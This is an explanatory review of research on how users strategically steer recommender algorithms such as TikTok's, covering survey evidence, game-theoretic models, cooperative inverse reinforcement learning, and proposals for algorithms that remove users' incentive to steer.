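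Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023, partly to inform their model of strategic users. Of the 100 people whose answers they analysed, about 60% said they did something to curate their feed. About 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar buttons. A few watched things they didn't like so that TikTok would not infer that they disliked the whole category. One respondent watched videos from the "right" categories to the end, even when they weren't interested, and skipped videos from the "wrong" ones.

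Haupt and colleagues also asked 100 people what they would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. This is close to asking how they would behave if the recommender stopped learning, the comparison that defines distortion. About 30% said they would watch different things. Ten would watch content they didn't want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos. Nine would watch things they liked but didn't want to fill their feed with, and another nine would explore new topics. The first reason is closer to privacy than to steering, so only about 18 of the 100 said they were holding back because of what TikTok would show them next. A further 14 would change nothing because they did not want to lose personalised recommendations. They evidently understood that the feed depends on their data, but were content with what it learned.

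The sample was small and unrepresentative. Haupt and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and got 118 responses, 100 of them complete. More than 80% of respondents were white, and about half were between 40 and 69, much older than the average TikTok user. With 100 people, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which doesn't account for bias in who signs up for such work. The researchers never used the word "strategize" and tried to avoid leading questions, but they asked about curation near the end, after several questions meant to get people thinking about how TikTok categorises them. This order may have raised the number who said yes.

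Younger users of Chinese platforms describe similar habits. Of the 34 people interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, 25 were between 18 and 25. To influence their feed, 20 participants deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 started new searches, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using the app for a while or switched to another. Only four mentioned lingering on a post, and two mentioned likes. One talked aloud near their phone, believing the platform was listening. Because the participants were volunteers and the counts cover only what came up in conversation, they are weak evidence of how common each habit is in general.

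In both studies, many of the most common actions are ones that a passive user would also take. People swipe past posts they dislike and watch videos they enjoy, whether or not they are thinking about the algorithm. In these cases, steering users differ only in their intention, and the platform receives the same data either way. Someone who finishes a dull video because it belongs to a category they want to see more of is distorting their consumption, but the surveys do not show how often people do this or how much viewing it affects.

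Some people try to steer other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, in which 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

### Users' theories of their feeds

Researchers often call people's informal explanations of how a technology, such as a recommender, behaves "folk theories". Motahhare Eslami and colleagues described folk theories of social media feeds in 2016, and several later studies examined TikTok. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* summarises 2021 work by Daniel Klug and colleagues, who found that TikTok users often think the algorithm depends mainly on how much engagement a video gets, when its creator posts it and how many hashtags it has. Ellen Simpson and colleagues studied LGBTQ+ users who try to make TikTok reflect particular parts of their identity, and Angela Lee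 and colleagues studied how people understand themselves through the content TikTok personalises for them.

Folk theories can be detailed. An interviewee in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* thought that after someone marks a post "Not interested", the platform shows slightly fewer similar posts to test whether they notice, and cuts back further only if they keep objecting. Another avoided the button and swiped past instead, because she believed that if many people used it on a post, the post might not reach those who needed it. Two people with the same tastes can therefore send different signals if their theories differ, as the model of strategic users predicts.

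Users also have theories about which interests go together. Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch on TikTok if they wanted more sport in their feed but had no sports videos to choose from. Most picked videos about beard-cutting and weight loss. To see less make-up content, most chose videos about American football and weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by which content is traditionally for men or for women. They were predicting how the recommender would infer one interest from another, and matrix factorisation makes roughly this kind of inference. The task shows that people can reason this way when asked, but not that they usually do.

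However, understanding the recommender is not enough to steer it. Two respondents knew that the algorithm learned from their viewing but still sent it signals they didn't intend. One believed that TikTok kept showing them certain videos because they almost always got "sucked into" watching them. The other wanted clean stand-up comedy but could not tell while scrolling which routines would be clean, so they watched a lot of stand-up and concluded that they were training the algorithm badly.

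### How common is it?

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Craig Boutilier and two colleagues at Google Research expect strategic behaviour by users to be limited, "if existent at all". They think users rarely consider how a whole system of users, creators and algorithms will respond to them, and that creators and sellers are much more likely to plan around the recommender. When users do act strategically, the researchers expect that it will often be to support a favourite artist or creator, so users' aims will mostly be compatible with the platform's.

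Part of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues call an action strategic if the person taking it anticipates how another agent will act or react. A listener who plays a track they don't much like, so that the recommender will suggest better ones by the same artist, may only be planning, because they can treat the recommender as a fixed part of their environment. The listener becomes strategic if they think the recommender is promoting certain content regardless of their interests and try to prevent this. By this standard, the Blink-182 fan is a planner, while the YouTube user who sends contradictory signals comes closer to being strategic. Both are strategic in Cen and colleagues' sense, because both choose their reactions to influence later recommendations.

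The rest of the disagreement is about facts. The music experiment is evidence against the sceptics on one point, since it shows that what people believe about an algorithm can noticeably change how they behave towards it. Boutilier and colleagues offer no data for their prediction that most users simply pick what they like best, but they may still be right that the effect on most people's consumption is small. Participants in the experiment had just read about the algorithm, a reminder that TikTok users don't get, and had only ten minutes of listening in which to influence it. Cen and colleagues, however, think that steering may be even more common on TikTok, where people are more aware of the algorithm.

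Platform logs cover far more people, but they rarely show what users intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform where a sleep-reminder campaign prompted viewing. The platform's algorithm learned from that viewing and then encouraged more late-night use. This could have happened without any user meaning to influence the algorithm. To detect steering in a log, researchers would also need to know what users believed, or to change those beliefs as Cen and colleagues did.

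The experiment also could not show whether people steer well. The songs were random, so participants could not see during the sessions whether their efforts improved anything. Cen and colleagues leave open whether steering makes users better off.

There is even less evidence on whether people try to protect their tastes from the recommender, which is what resisting user tampering would require. Most of those who steer want a feed that suits their present tastes better or has more variety. One of Cen and colleagues' participants said that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow", but they were worried that the algorithm would pigeonhole them, not that it would change their tastes. The closest examples of resistance are three interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* who switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, either for privacy or to avoid becoming addicted. All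 three eventually switched it back on because the posts had become less relevant and less engaging.

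## Signalling tastes to a recommender that shares the user's goals

Most of the people who said they steer their feed wanted it to suit them better. Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users and found that many don't simply watch what they like and leave the rest to the software. They also built a game in which the recommender's only goal is the user's enjoyment. Users in this game still distort what they watch, and some of them end up worse off.

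### The game

The recommender first commits to a policy that assigns a kind of content to every possible viewing record. During the cold start, the early phase in which it knows little about the user, it shows varied content to learn more. The user knows the policy and decides how much of each kind to watch. The recommender then applies the policy to the user's record and shows the kind it assigns from then on.

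In Haupt and colleagues' model, users can steer the recommender only during the cold start, because it learns nothing afterwards. Real recommenders keep learning, but the model separates the two phases to make the incentives easier to see. It also leaves out conflicts of interest, such as a recommender built to increase viewing time beyond what is good for the user.

A recommender that shares the user's goals must still infer their tastes from what they watched, without knowing what they enjoyed, and a short record can mislead. A jazz lover who came across no jazz during the cold start will have a record much like that of someone who dislikes it. Users who care about later recommendations therefore have a reason to make their records show their tastes more clearly.

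To work out what users do, Haupt and colleagues give each user a liking rate for each kind of content, which is the probability of enjoying an item of that kind. The user chooses a watching rate, the share of those items to watch. Watching an item they like is worth 1 point, watching one they dislike costs 1 point, and skipping is worth 0. If the liking rate is θ, the watching rate is a, and the cold start shows p items of this kind on average, the expected enjoyment is

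p × (2 × min(θ, a) − a).

This is highest when a = θ. Users who watch less than that miss items they would have liked, and users who watch more sit through items they dislike. A passive user therefore watches exactly what they like, so their record is an undistorted but noisy measure of their tastes.

The number of items of a given kind that a user watches follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. Its mean is p × a, so the probability of watching none is e^(−pa). A user who watches one item of a kind on average will therefore watch none 37% of the time.

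After the cold start, the user receives the liking rate of the chosen content multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 5/6, which gives an effective horizon of six steps, the multiplier is 5.

### Taking clicks at face value or anticipating steering

Haupt and colleagues solve the game for two kinds of recommender. In what they call a naive platform equilibrium, the recommender chooses the best policy for the records it sees, assuming that everyone watches what they like. Users meanwhile choose the watching rates that serve them best under that policy. The recommender's statistical reasoning is sound apart from its false assumption about users.

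In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the recommender accounts for steering. Using the distribution of tastes in the population, it works out how users would respond to each policy and commits to the one with the best outcome. This can't lower average enjoyment, because the recommender could always commit to the naive policy and get the same response from users.

The true distribution of tastes is hard to know when the available data come from people who steer. Haupt and colleagues suggest relying on likes, follows and similar buttons, since users can press them without giving up content they enjoy. But that also makes buttons easy to use for steering, as with the Blink-182 fan's thumbs-up.

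### Why patient users distort

The main theorem concerns the recommender that takes clicks at face value. The theorem assumes that every liking rate is strictly between 0 and 1, that the recommender's policy shows at least two kinds of content, and that no user is indifferent between the kinds it shows. Then, for any discount factor above some threshold less than 1, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to watch what they like.

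To see why, suppose that everyone did watch what they like. The recommender's best policy would then be the same however patient users were. Since this policy shows different content for different records, some user could improve their chance of getting their favourite by never watching some other kind of content. Call the resulting gain in later enjoyment C per step. Over the whole future, the gain is C × δ/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The cost is the enjoyment lost in the cold start, which is at most the liking rate θ of the content given up and doesn't depend on patience. The gain is larger once

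δ > θ/(C + θ).

Distortion benefits the user only if their effective horizon is longer than 1 + θ/C steps. For example, if giving up content with a liking rate of θ = 0.5 adds C = 0.1 to later enjoyment per step, distortion benefits anyone who looks more than six steps ahead.

The theorem shows only that at least one kind of user distorts their behavior. Haupt and colleagues use an example to find out which users do so and whether it hurts them.

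### A majority and a minority

Their example has a majority and a minority who share a taste for mainstream content, but it contains numerical slips. The formula for the minority's size makes it 56% to 58% of all users, and part of the calculation leaves out how often the cold start shows each kind of content. The illustration below keeps the example's structure but uses different numbers. Each user sees one item of each kind on average, and the future counts five times as much as the present.

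| Content | Liking rate of majority users (70%) | Liking rate of minority users (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0 |
| Mainstream | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minority | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose that minority users avoid mainstream content. A recommender that takes clicks at face value then infers that they dislike it, and treats watching it as a sign that a user belongs to the majority. It shows minority content to anyone who has watched some, and majority content to anyone who has watched only majority or mainstream items. Among users who have watched nothing, minority users outnumber majority users (12.2% of the population versus 10.5%), so the recommender shows minority content to both groups.

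A minority user who skips mainstream content gets 0.9 in enjoyment from minority content during the cold start. The recommender is then certain to show them minority content, worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, for a total of 5.40. Watching mainstream content as well would double their cold-start enjoyment to 1.8. But they would have a 24% chance of watching some mainstream items and no minority ones, and the recommender would then show them majority content, which they never enjoy. Their later enjoyment would fall to 3.41 on average, and their total to 5.21. Minority users therefore do better by skipping mainstream content, and this produces the data that led the recommender to associate mainstream content with the majority.

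Now suppose that everyone watches what they like. Watching mainstream content no longer distinguishes the groups, and the recommender learns that both groups enjoy it. It shows mainstream content to users who have watched neither majority nor minority items. Minority users now get 6.30, and nobody can do better by changing what they watch, so this is also an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because the illustration has liking rates of 0 and 1, and minority users like mainstream and minority content equally.

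| Outcome | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Minority users skip mainstream content | 5.40 | 6.15 |
| Everyone watches what they like | 6.30 | 6.72 |
| Everyone watches what they like, and the recommender shows everyone mainstream content | 6.30 | 6.40 |

Majority users never distort, but they are also worse off when minority users do, because majority users with blank records are shown minority content. The last row corresponds to an observation by Haupt and colleagues that a recommender with no personalisation can do better than one that learns from distorted data. To choose this policy, however, the recommender needs evidence that both groups like mainstream content, which it can't get while the minority avoids that content.

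In the abstract of a March 2023 talk, Haupt and colleagues describe the harm as unfair access, because when minority users watch mainstream content, the algorithm suppresses the content that only they enjoy. The illustration supports this only if the minority makes up at least about 29% of users. With a smaller minority, majority content would be the better guess for a user with a blank record, so minority users would gain nothing by skipping mainstream content and the worse equilibrium would disappear.

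Counting recommendations would not reveal the harm to minority users, because the recommender shows minority content to more people in the worse equilibrium. About 40% of users get it there, although the minority is only 30% of the population, compared with 18% when everyone watches what they like. Minority users are worse off only because of the mainstream videos they skip.

Noise can also affect minorities when no users steer the recommender. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a recommender that shares its users' goals, gets a noisy reading of each user's group, and shows the content more likely to suit them. If the noise is symmetric, meaning that readings of the two groups err in mirror-image ways, the share of users who get minority content is at most the minority's share of the population. With other kinds of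 noise, it can be anywhere from zero to twice that share. For a minority of 10%, it reaches the upper limit when the recommender identifies every minority user correctly but mistakes an equal number of majority users for minority users. Minority users then always get what they want, and majority users get it 89% of the time. Whether a short record is bad for a minority therefore depends on which group the recommender misreads more often.

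### Does steering hurt the rest of the group?

Haupt and colleagues also claim that users who distort their behaviour harm other members of their own group. Their theorem covers populations with two groups. If one group distorts, a member who kept their own behaviour unchanged would do at least as well if the other members stopped distorting. The idea is that distortion makes the group look more extreme than it is, so the recommender is less likely to identify ordinary members as belonging to it.

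In the illustration, the two sides of this comparison are equal, because a minority user who kept skipping mainstream content would get 5.40 whether or not the others skipped it. The others' skipping instead harms this user by making mainstream content too risky to watch.

The theorem isn't true in general. Its proof assumes that when a group stops distorting, the recommender will still assign to that group every record it did before. This can fail if we change the illustration slightly, so that minority users like mainstream content only half the time. They still do best by skipping it, with a total of 5.40 against 5.18. If all but one of them start watching it, fewer will have blank records, and the minority's share of all blank records falls from 54% to 41%. The recommender then does better to show mainstream content to users with blank records, and the total for the one who still skips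 it drops to 4.59.

The users who stopped skipping don't gain either. If all minority users watch what they like, each gets about 5.07, less than the 5.40 each gets when they all skip. In this version, steering benefits the group. Whether steering helps or harms the other members therefore depends on how much they enjoy the content they give up and on what the recommender infers from a blank record.

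### Three remedies

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes for recommenders that don't know the true distribution of tastes.

**Weighting minorities up.** The recommender can act as if a minority were larger than it appears in the data, much as engineers duplicate rare examples in a training set. Haupt and colleagues show that the minority would then be at least as well off at some watching rates, but they don't show that its members would choose those rates. They also acknowledge that the recommender may show other users more content they dislike. In the illustration, weighting the minority up has no effect because users with blank records already get minority content. Weighting it down to less than 29% would work better because skipping mainstream content would no longer help anyone.

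Watching mainstream content reveals little about a user's tastes, so the recommender can promise to ignore it when making later recommendations, like an automatic incognito mode. If users believe this, they have no reason to skip mainstream content. In the illustration, the promise leads to the better equilibrium, provided the recommender can show mainstream content when it is unsure about a user.

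If the recommender can show only majority or minority content, the remedy leaves minority users worse off. Majority content is then the better guess for an unclear record, and minority users get 4.54, less than when they were skipping. They even watch the tenth of minority items they dislike, to improve their chances of being recognised. Majority users get 6.90, so the average still rises. Haupt and colleagues note that this remedy can make later recommendations worse for the minority, but they argue that such promises can't lead to worse equilibria. Their proof relies on the claim that removing some of a player's options never creates new equilibria, which is false in general because the removed options may be what made an outcome unstable.

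The recommender can change what it shows during the cold start. Content that everyone likes makes this period more enjoyable, but it rarely reveals as much about each user as content that divides the groups. In the illustration, a cold start of three mainstream items reveals nothing about who belongs to which group. But if the recommender then keeps showing mainstream content, everyone gets a total of 7.20, more than in any of the outcomes above. This works only because mainstream content is nearly as good as each user's favourite. If everyone liked it half the time, the total would be 4.00.

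A longer cold start also helps. If users met each kind of content twice on average, a minority user facing the same policy would get 7.48 by watching mainstream content and 6.30 by skipping it, so the worse equilibrium would disappear. Users would lose twice as much by skipping, and the chance of being mistaken for a majority user would fall from 24% to 14%. In the model, being shown unwanted items doesn't reduce a user's payoff, but real users might leave before a longer cold start ended.

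### Teaching a machine what one wants

Researchers in robotics and AI safety study similar behaviour as a form of teaching. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way for a machine to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. It describes a game in which a person and a robot act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what is rewarded. Both therefore benefit when the person teaches the robot what is rewarded.

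One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are much more valuable and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. In the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at 0.5.

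Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned from a demonstration which parts of a grid were valuable. They used 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching visited other valuable areas too. The robot interpreted both demonstrations as if the demonstrator were ignoring it, but did significantly better after the teaching ones.

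Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in larger problems. They made the calculations much faster and applied them to tasks such as cooking, in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't tell the robot which. The person sometimes takes a worse action because it shows more clearly what they want, and the robot makes up for the loss by learning sooner.

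Haupt and colleagues note that their game can be seen as a problem of this kind, with a recommender in place of the robot and many people instead of one. In the grid simulations, teaching helped even though the robot took demonstrations at face value, because it interpreted them in a fixed way. A recommender adjusts its interpretation to how its users behave, so when minority users skip mainstream content, they change what the recommender infers about everyone who watches it.

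The worse equilibrium in the illustration could persist even if the recommender knew both groups' liking rates and how they behaved, as long as it responded to each record as it came instead of committing to a policy. If other minority users skipped mainstream content, a record with only mainstream items would almost certainly belong to a majority user, so a minority user would still get 5.40 by skipping and 5.21 by watching. Everyone does better in the other equilibrium. No single user can bring it about, but the recommender can by committing to its policy first.

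Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work the problem of how two sides come to agree on what signals mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a newer name for the same framework, shows how hard this problem is. It gives the first efficient learning methods guaranteed, in repeated play, to eventually earn an average reward of at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would earn. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction. The guarantee requires both the assistant and the person to follow prescribed learning methods, and a recommender can't expect that of its users.

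A recommender that anticipates steering also takes a risk, because some users may not steer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this problem for robots. A literal robot assumes that people simply pursue their goals, while a pedagogic robot assumes that they are trying to teach a literal one. In any game with shared payoffs, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

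1. a pedagogic robot with a person who teaches
2. a literal robot with a person who teaches
3. a literal robot with a person who doesn't
4. a pedagogic robot with a person who doesn't

The proof compares each combination with the next. The pedagogic robot's strategy is the best response to a person who teaches, so the first combination is at least as good as the second. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, which puts the second above the third. The literal robot's strategy is the best response to a person who doesn't teach, which puts the third above the fourth. It is therefore worse for the robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't than to assume that they aren't when they are.

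Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. But even with people who were, it was slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal robot. The model of teaching fit better for only 70% of the people asked to teach. Users of a recommender probably vary at least as much, since only some of them steer and they disagree about what the recommender measures. A recommender that anticipates steering is guaranteed not to lower average enjoyment only if it predicts users' responses correctly.

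Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal machines can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only sensible next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, placing it at the side or on top is equally good. If a literal robot initially gives the wanted shape a probability of b, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot builds the wrong shape. When b is below one third, no move the person makes at this point can prevent that mistake.

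A robot that expects people to teach it assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top, so it can tell from a block at the side which shape the person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot responds more readily to people's actions, whether or not they mean to teach. A recommender that worked this way would give users who steer their feeds more control over them. But it could also read too much into the clicks of users who don't, which is the error Milli and Dragan warn about.

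## How strategic behaviour misleads the platform's data

In Haupt and colleagues' game, the recommender learns during the cold start and then stops. Real platforms keep learning, and their engineers use clicks collected under one algorithm to help choose the next. Cen and colleagues (2023) model a platform that learns continually and whose goals may differ from its users'. They find that users' steering can help the platform while it keeps the same algorithm, but can mislead it when it considers changing the algorithm.

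### A platform with a list of user models

The platform starts with a finite list of user models. Each model is a guess about how the user behaves, and gives a probability for every response to every item. The platform also assigns each model a weight, which is its estimate of the probability that the model is right. At each step it recommends an item according to the current weights, observes the response and updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

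new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the response.

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If a click has a probability of 80% under one model and 20% under another, observing a click multiplies the odds in favour of the first model over the second by four.

The platform moves first, committing to its list of models and to a rule for turning weights into recommendations. The user knows both and chooses one lasting way of responding to each item, so they can't behave strategically for a week and then stop. Shirali reverses the order, so that users commit first and the algorithm responds.

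To predict where the weights end up, Cen and colleagues use a theorem by the economist Mira Frick and two coauthors. They remove any model that another model on the list outpredicts no matter what the platform recommends, then repeat with the models that remain. In the long run, all the weight is on the models left at the end, often just one. A strategic user works out which models would remain under each way of responding, and chooses the response with the highest long-run payoff per step after subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. If several models could remain, the user assumes the worst case.

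### Why delay does not stop steering

Most models of forward-looking people use a discounted sum of payoffs, and in those models a platform can discourage steering by waiting before it uses new data. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, calculate how well this works. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is δ and the learner sees each response only after D steps, then the most a person can gain later by responding differently now is

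δ^D / (1 − δ).

No user would give up more than this limit in a single step. With δ = 0.9, a delay of about 50 steps reduces the limit to roughly 0.05. With δ = 0.99, reaching the same limit takes a delay of about 750 steps. The delay slows learning, but Haghtalab and colleagues design algorithms that keep the resulting loss small.

In Cen and colleagues' model, users care only about the long run, so a delay of 50 or 750 steps doesn't discourage steering. It changes when the platform settles on a user model, but not which one. Cen and colleagues chose the long-run payoff partly because it avoids difficult calculations, and they offer no data for their view that people care little about timing. If real users discount the future even slightly, a long enough delay should discourage steering, though someone scrolling through short videos may get through 750 items in a few days.

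### Comedy and horror

Cen and colleagues' main example is a platform with two kinds of film, horror and comedy. The platform earns 1 for every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like, loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike, and gets nothing by ignoring a film. The platform's list has three models of a user: one clicks only on horror, one only on comedy, and one on anything. Apart from an occasional random pick, the platform recommends films in proportion to the user's estimated probability of clicking on them. This produces a feed that is 99% horror for a horror-only user, and half horror and half comedy for a user who clicks on anything.

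In a draft of the paper, Cen and colleagues give numbers for a user who likes four-fifths of the horror films and one-fifth of the comedies. If this user is naive, they click on every film they like. Their first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model for good, because that model gave such a click a probability of zero. The platform settles on the model that clicks on anything, and the user and the platform each get

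0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 1/2 per recommendation.

A strategic user ignores every comedy. Suppose the third model expects clicks on 80% of all films. It then puts the probability that the user ignores a given comedy at 20%, while the horror-only model puts it at 100%. Each ignored comedy therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the horror-only model by five. Once the feed is 99% horror, both sides get 0.99 × 4/5, or about 0.79. The user still has to ignore comedies they would enjoy, but these now make up only one recommendation in 500.

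A user gains from steering here if they like some films of both kinds but a larger share of one kind, and if the random picks are rare enough. Someone who likes only horror has no reason to steer, because the horror-only model already suits them.

The platform never loses clicks to steering in this example. It earns 1 from a click on a disliked film, which costs the user 1, so its payoff is always at least as high as the user's. A naive user clicks only on films they like, which makes the two payoffs equal. And a strategic user does at least as well as a naive one. Therefore

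platform with strategic user ≥ strategic user ≥ naive user = platform with naive user.

This argument requires a click on a liked film to be worth the same to the user and the platform. If comedies instead carried better adverts, and a click on one earned the platform 5, the platform would get 0.90 from the naive user and only 0.79 from the strategic one. Cen and colleagues similarly state that, in general, steering helps the platform if its interests are aligned closely enough with the user's, which they say in their draft follows almost by definition.

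### Data that do not carry over

Suppose the platform is considering a filter that demotes toxic films, and uses its existing data to predict the effect. Cen and colleagues prove that the platform can get the direction of the effect wrong. If there are at least four films of each kind, then for some tastes and some filter, the platform predicts its present payoff correctly and expects the filter to lower it, but the filter would raise it.

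The smallest case the proof covers has four horror films and four comedies, and the user likes three of the horror films and two of the comedies. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is random, and the filter cuts the weight of the three liked horror films and the two disliked comedies to a hundredth. The table gives the long-run payoff, which is the same for the user and the platform because this user never clicks on a film they dislike.

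| The user clicks on | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Liked horror films only | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| All liked films | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Liked comedies only | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Before the filter, the user does best by clicking only on horror. The platform settles on the horror-only model. If that model uses a 75% click rate for horror films, the platform predicts its payoff exactly, at 0.743. It expects the filter to slightly reduce the share of horror in the feed and lower the payoff to 0.735. But the filter buries the horror films this user likes, so they switch to comedies, which the platform has never seen them click on, and the payoff rises to 0.99.

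The platform could instead try the filter on a random group of users, but a short trial might mislead it even more. At first, users would go on ignoring comedies out of habit, so the measured payoff would be close to 0.03. It would reach 0.99 only after they had noticed the change and adapted.

Some of the error comes from crude models, since the platform can't tell which horror films the user likes. It would misjudge a naive user too, predicting 0.75 both before and after the filter. To exclude this explanation, Cen and colleagues' general theorem gives the platform a list so fine that some model on it comes close to any possible way of responding. The theorem also assumes that the platform shows every item at least occasionally, and that small changes in its recommendations can change its payoff. Then, however small a change of algorithm one allows, there is some change of that size, and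 some user, for which the platform's prediction is wrong by at least about

√(ζ² − 4(β − α)).

Here ζ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs that the platform could predict under the new algorithm. The variance of the platform's payoff always lies between α and β. If that variance doesn't depend on how the user behaves, the prediction can be wrong by the entire gap.

A small change can have such a large effect because a strategic user may have two very different plans that are almost equally good. For example, a ride-hailing driver might like doing only long trips about as much as doing only short ones, but dislike a mixture. The driver accepts only long trips so that the app will offer more of them. A slight change in fares could make short trips the better choice, even though the app's records would show the driver always declining them.

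When users are naive, the platform can predict its payoff under a new algorithm as accurately as it likes, because a naive user responds to each film in the same way whichever algorithm recommended it. This requires that the platform's list be fine enough and that the new algorithm treat similar users similarly.

The theorem for strategic users shows only that a troublesome user exists, and the user in the proof is unusual, with a payoff that is highest when the platform does either very well or very badly. The bound also disappears for a platform that earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users can make the variance of that payoff anything from 0, by never clicking, to 0.25, by clicking half the time. Since ζ is at most 1, the expression under the square root is then never positive. For platforms that count clicks, the film example is therefore better evidence than the theorem. It shows that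 data from strategic users can mislead a platform, including about what it would gain by manipulating them, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### More user models, fewer clicks

A platform might try to solve the problem by adding user models to its list. With strategic users, this can lower its payoff.

Suppose there are ten horror films, of which the user likes five, and ten comedies, of which they like one. Under the three original models, a user clicks on 99.9% of the films in their preferred category. By ignoring all comedies, the user gets a feed of 99% horror, and the user and the platform each get a payoff of about 0.50. The platform then adds a fourth model, of a user who clicks on half of everything. This model fits the strategic user's clicks much better than the horror-only model, under which a user ignores only one horror film in a thousand. To still be classified as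 a horror fan, the user would have to click on about 90% of the horror films in their feed, including about four-fifths of those they dislike, which would reduce their payoff to 0.10. They do better by clicking on whatever they like and accepting a mixed feed, which gives both sides 0.30.

The fourth model describes the user's clicks more accurately but leads to worse recommendations. If the platform instead added a model that predicted clicks on exactly the six films this user likes, steering would become unnecessary, and both sides would get almost 0.99. As Cen and colleagues point out, a platform can't easily know in advance whether a longer list will include the right model.

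They prove a more general version for platforms that would never do worse by adding models if users kept behaving in the same way. For every such platform whose payoff from each item is highest for a single response, there is a user and two lists of models, one containing the other, for which the platform's payoff is lower with the longer list. The shorter list in their proof has only one model, so the platform starts out unable to learn anything about its users. The film example is closer to what a real platform might do.

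### From likes to viewing time

Platforms can also look for a signal that users don't control. Cen and colleagues imagine that Facebook notices people choosing their likes strategically and starts to measure how long they pause on each post. This works until users find out and begin to manage their scrolling as well. Facebook then needs another signal, and users trust the platform less each time this happens.

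Some users treat scrolling as a signal to the platform. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, one interviewee called swiping the quickest way to deal with unwanted videos and said that the platform "learns from that behavior". Far more interviewees skipped posts to shape their feed than lingered on them, perhaps because lingering takes more time.

Viewing time is harder to fake than a like because users have to sit through a video they don't enjoy or leave one they enjoy. This should discourage some people from steering, which fits the weak results for listening time in the music experiment. A platform that moves to viewing time may therefore get fewer false signals overall but make steering more burdensome for those who continue.

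In the same experiment, the message about listening time also made people press "like" and "dislike" less often. A platform that kept interpreting likes as before could mistake this drop for a loss of interest in the music.

### Algorithms that give no reason to steer

Cen and colleagues propose removing the reason to steer instead. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy for a given user if it meets two conditions:

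1. The user's long-run payoff is at least as high with naive behaviour as with any other.
2. That payoff is at least κ.

The second condition is necessary because a useless algorithm can satisfy the first. If a platform recommends only videos that everyone dislikes, the naive response is to ignore them all, and users cannot do better by acting strategically.

An algorithm can be trustworthy for one person and not for another. On the original three-model film platform, a user who likes only horror has no reason to steer, but a user who also likes some comedies can raise their payoff from 0.50 to 0.79 by hiding that taste. A platform that showed everyone an equal mix of horror and comedy, whatever they clicked on, would be trustworthy for this second user with κ = 0.5. But the user and the platform would each get less than the 0.79 they get when the user steers. Removing the reason to steer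 benefits them only if the platform also finds another way to recommend suitable films.

Cen and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is to let users choose between several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. This helps people whose needs vary in ways the platform can't observe, such as a shopper who sometimes wants everyday clothes and sometimes an outfit for a special occasion. The shopper can pick a different algorithm for each need without protecting one profile from the other. On the film platform, a separate horror feed would give the comedy-liking user 0.79 without steering.

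But the alternatives have to be good enough. A chronological feed worth 0.5 would not stop this user from steering a personalised one worth 0.79. The three interviewees who switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu and later switched it back on faced a similar choice. One said he used the app much less without it, and came to value the time personalised recommendations save when he is looking for something specific.

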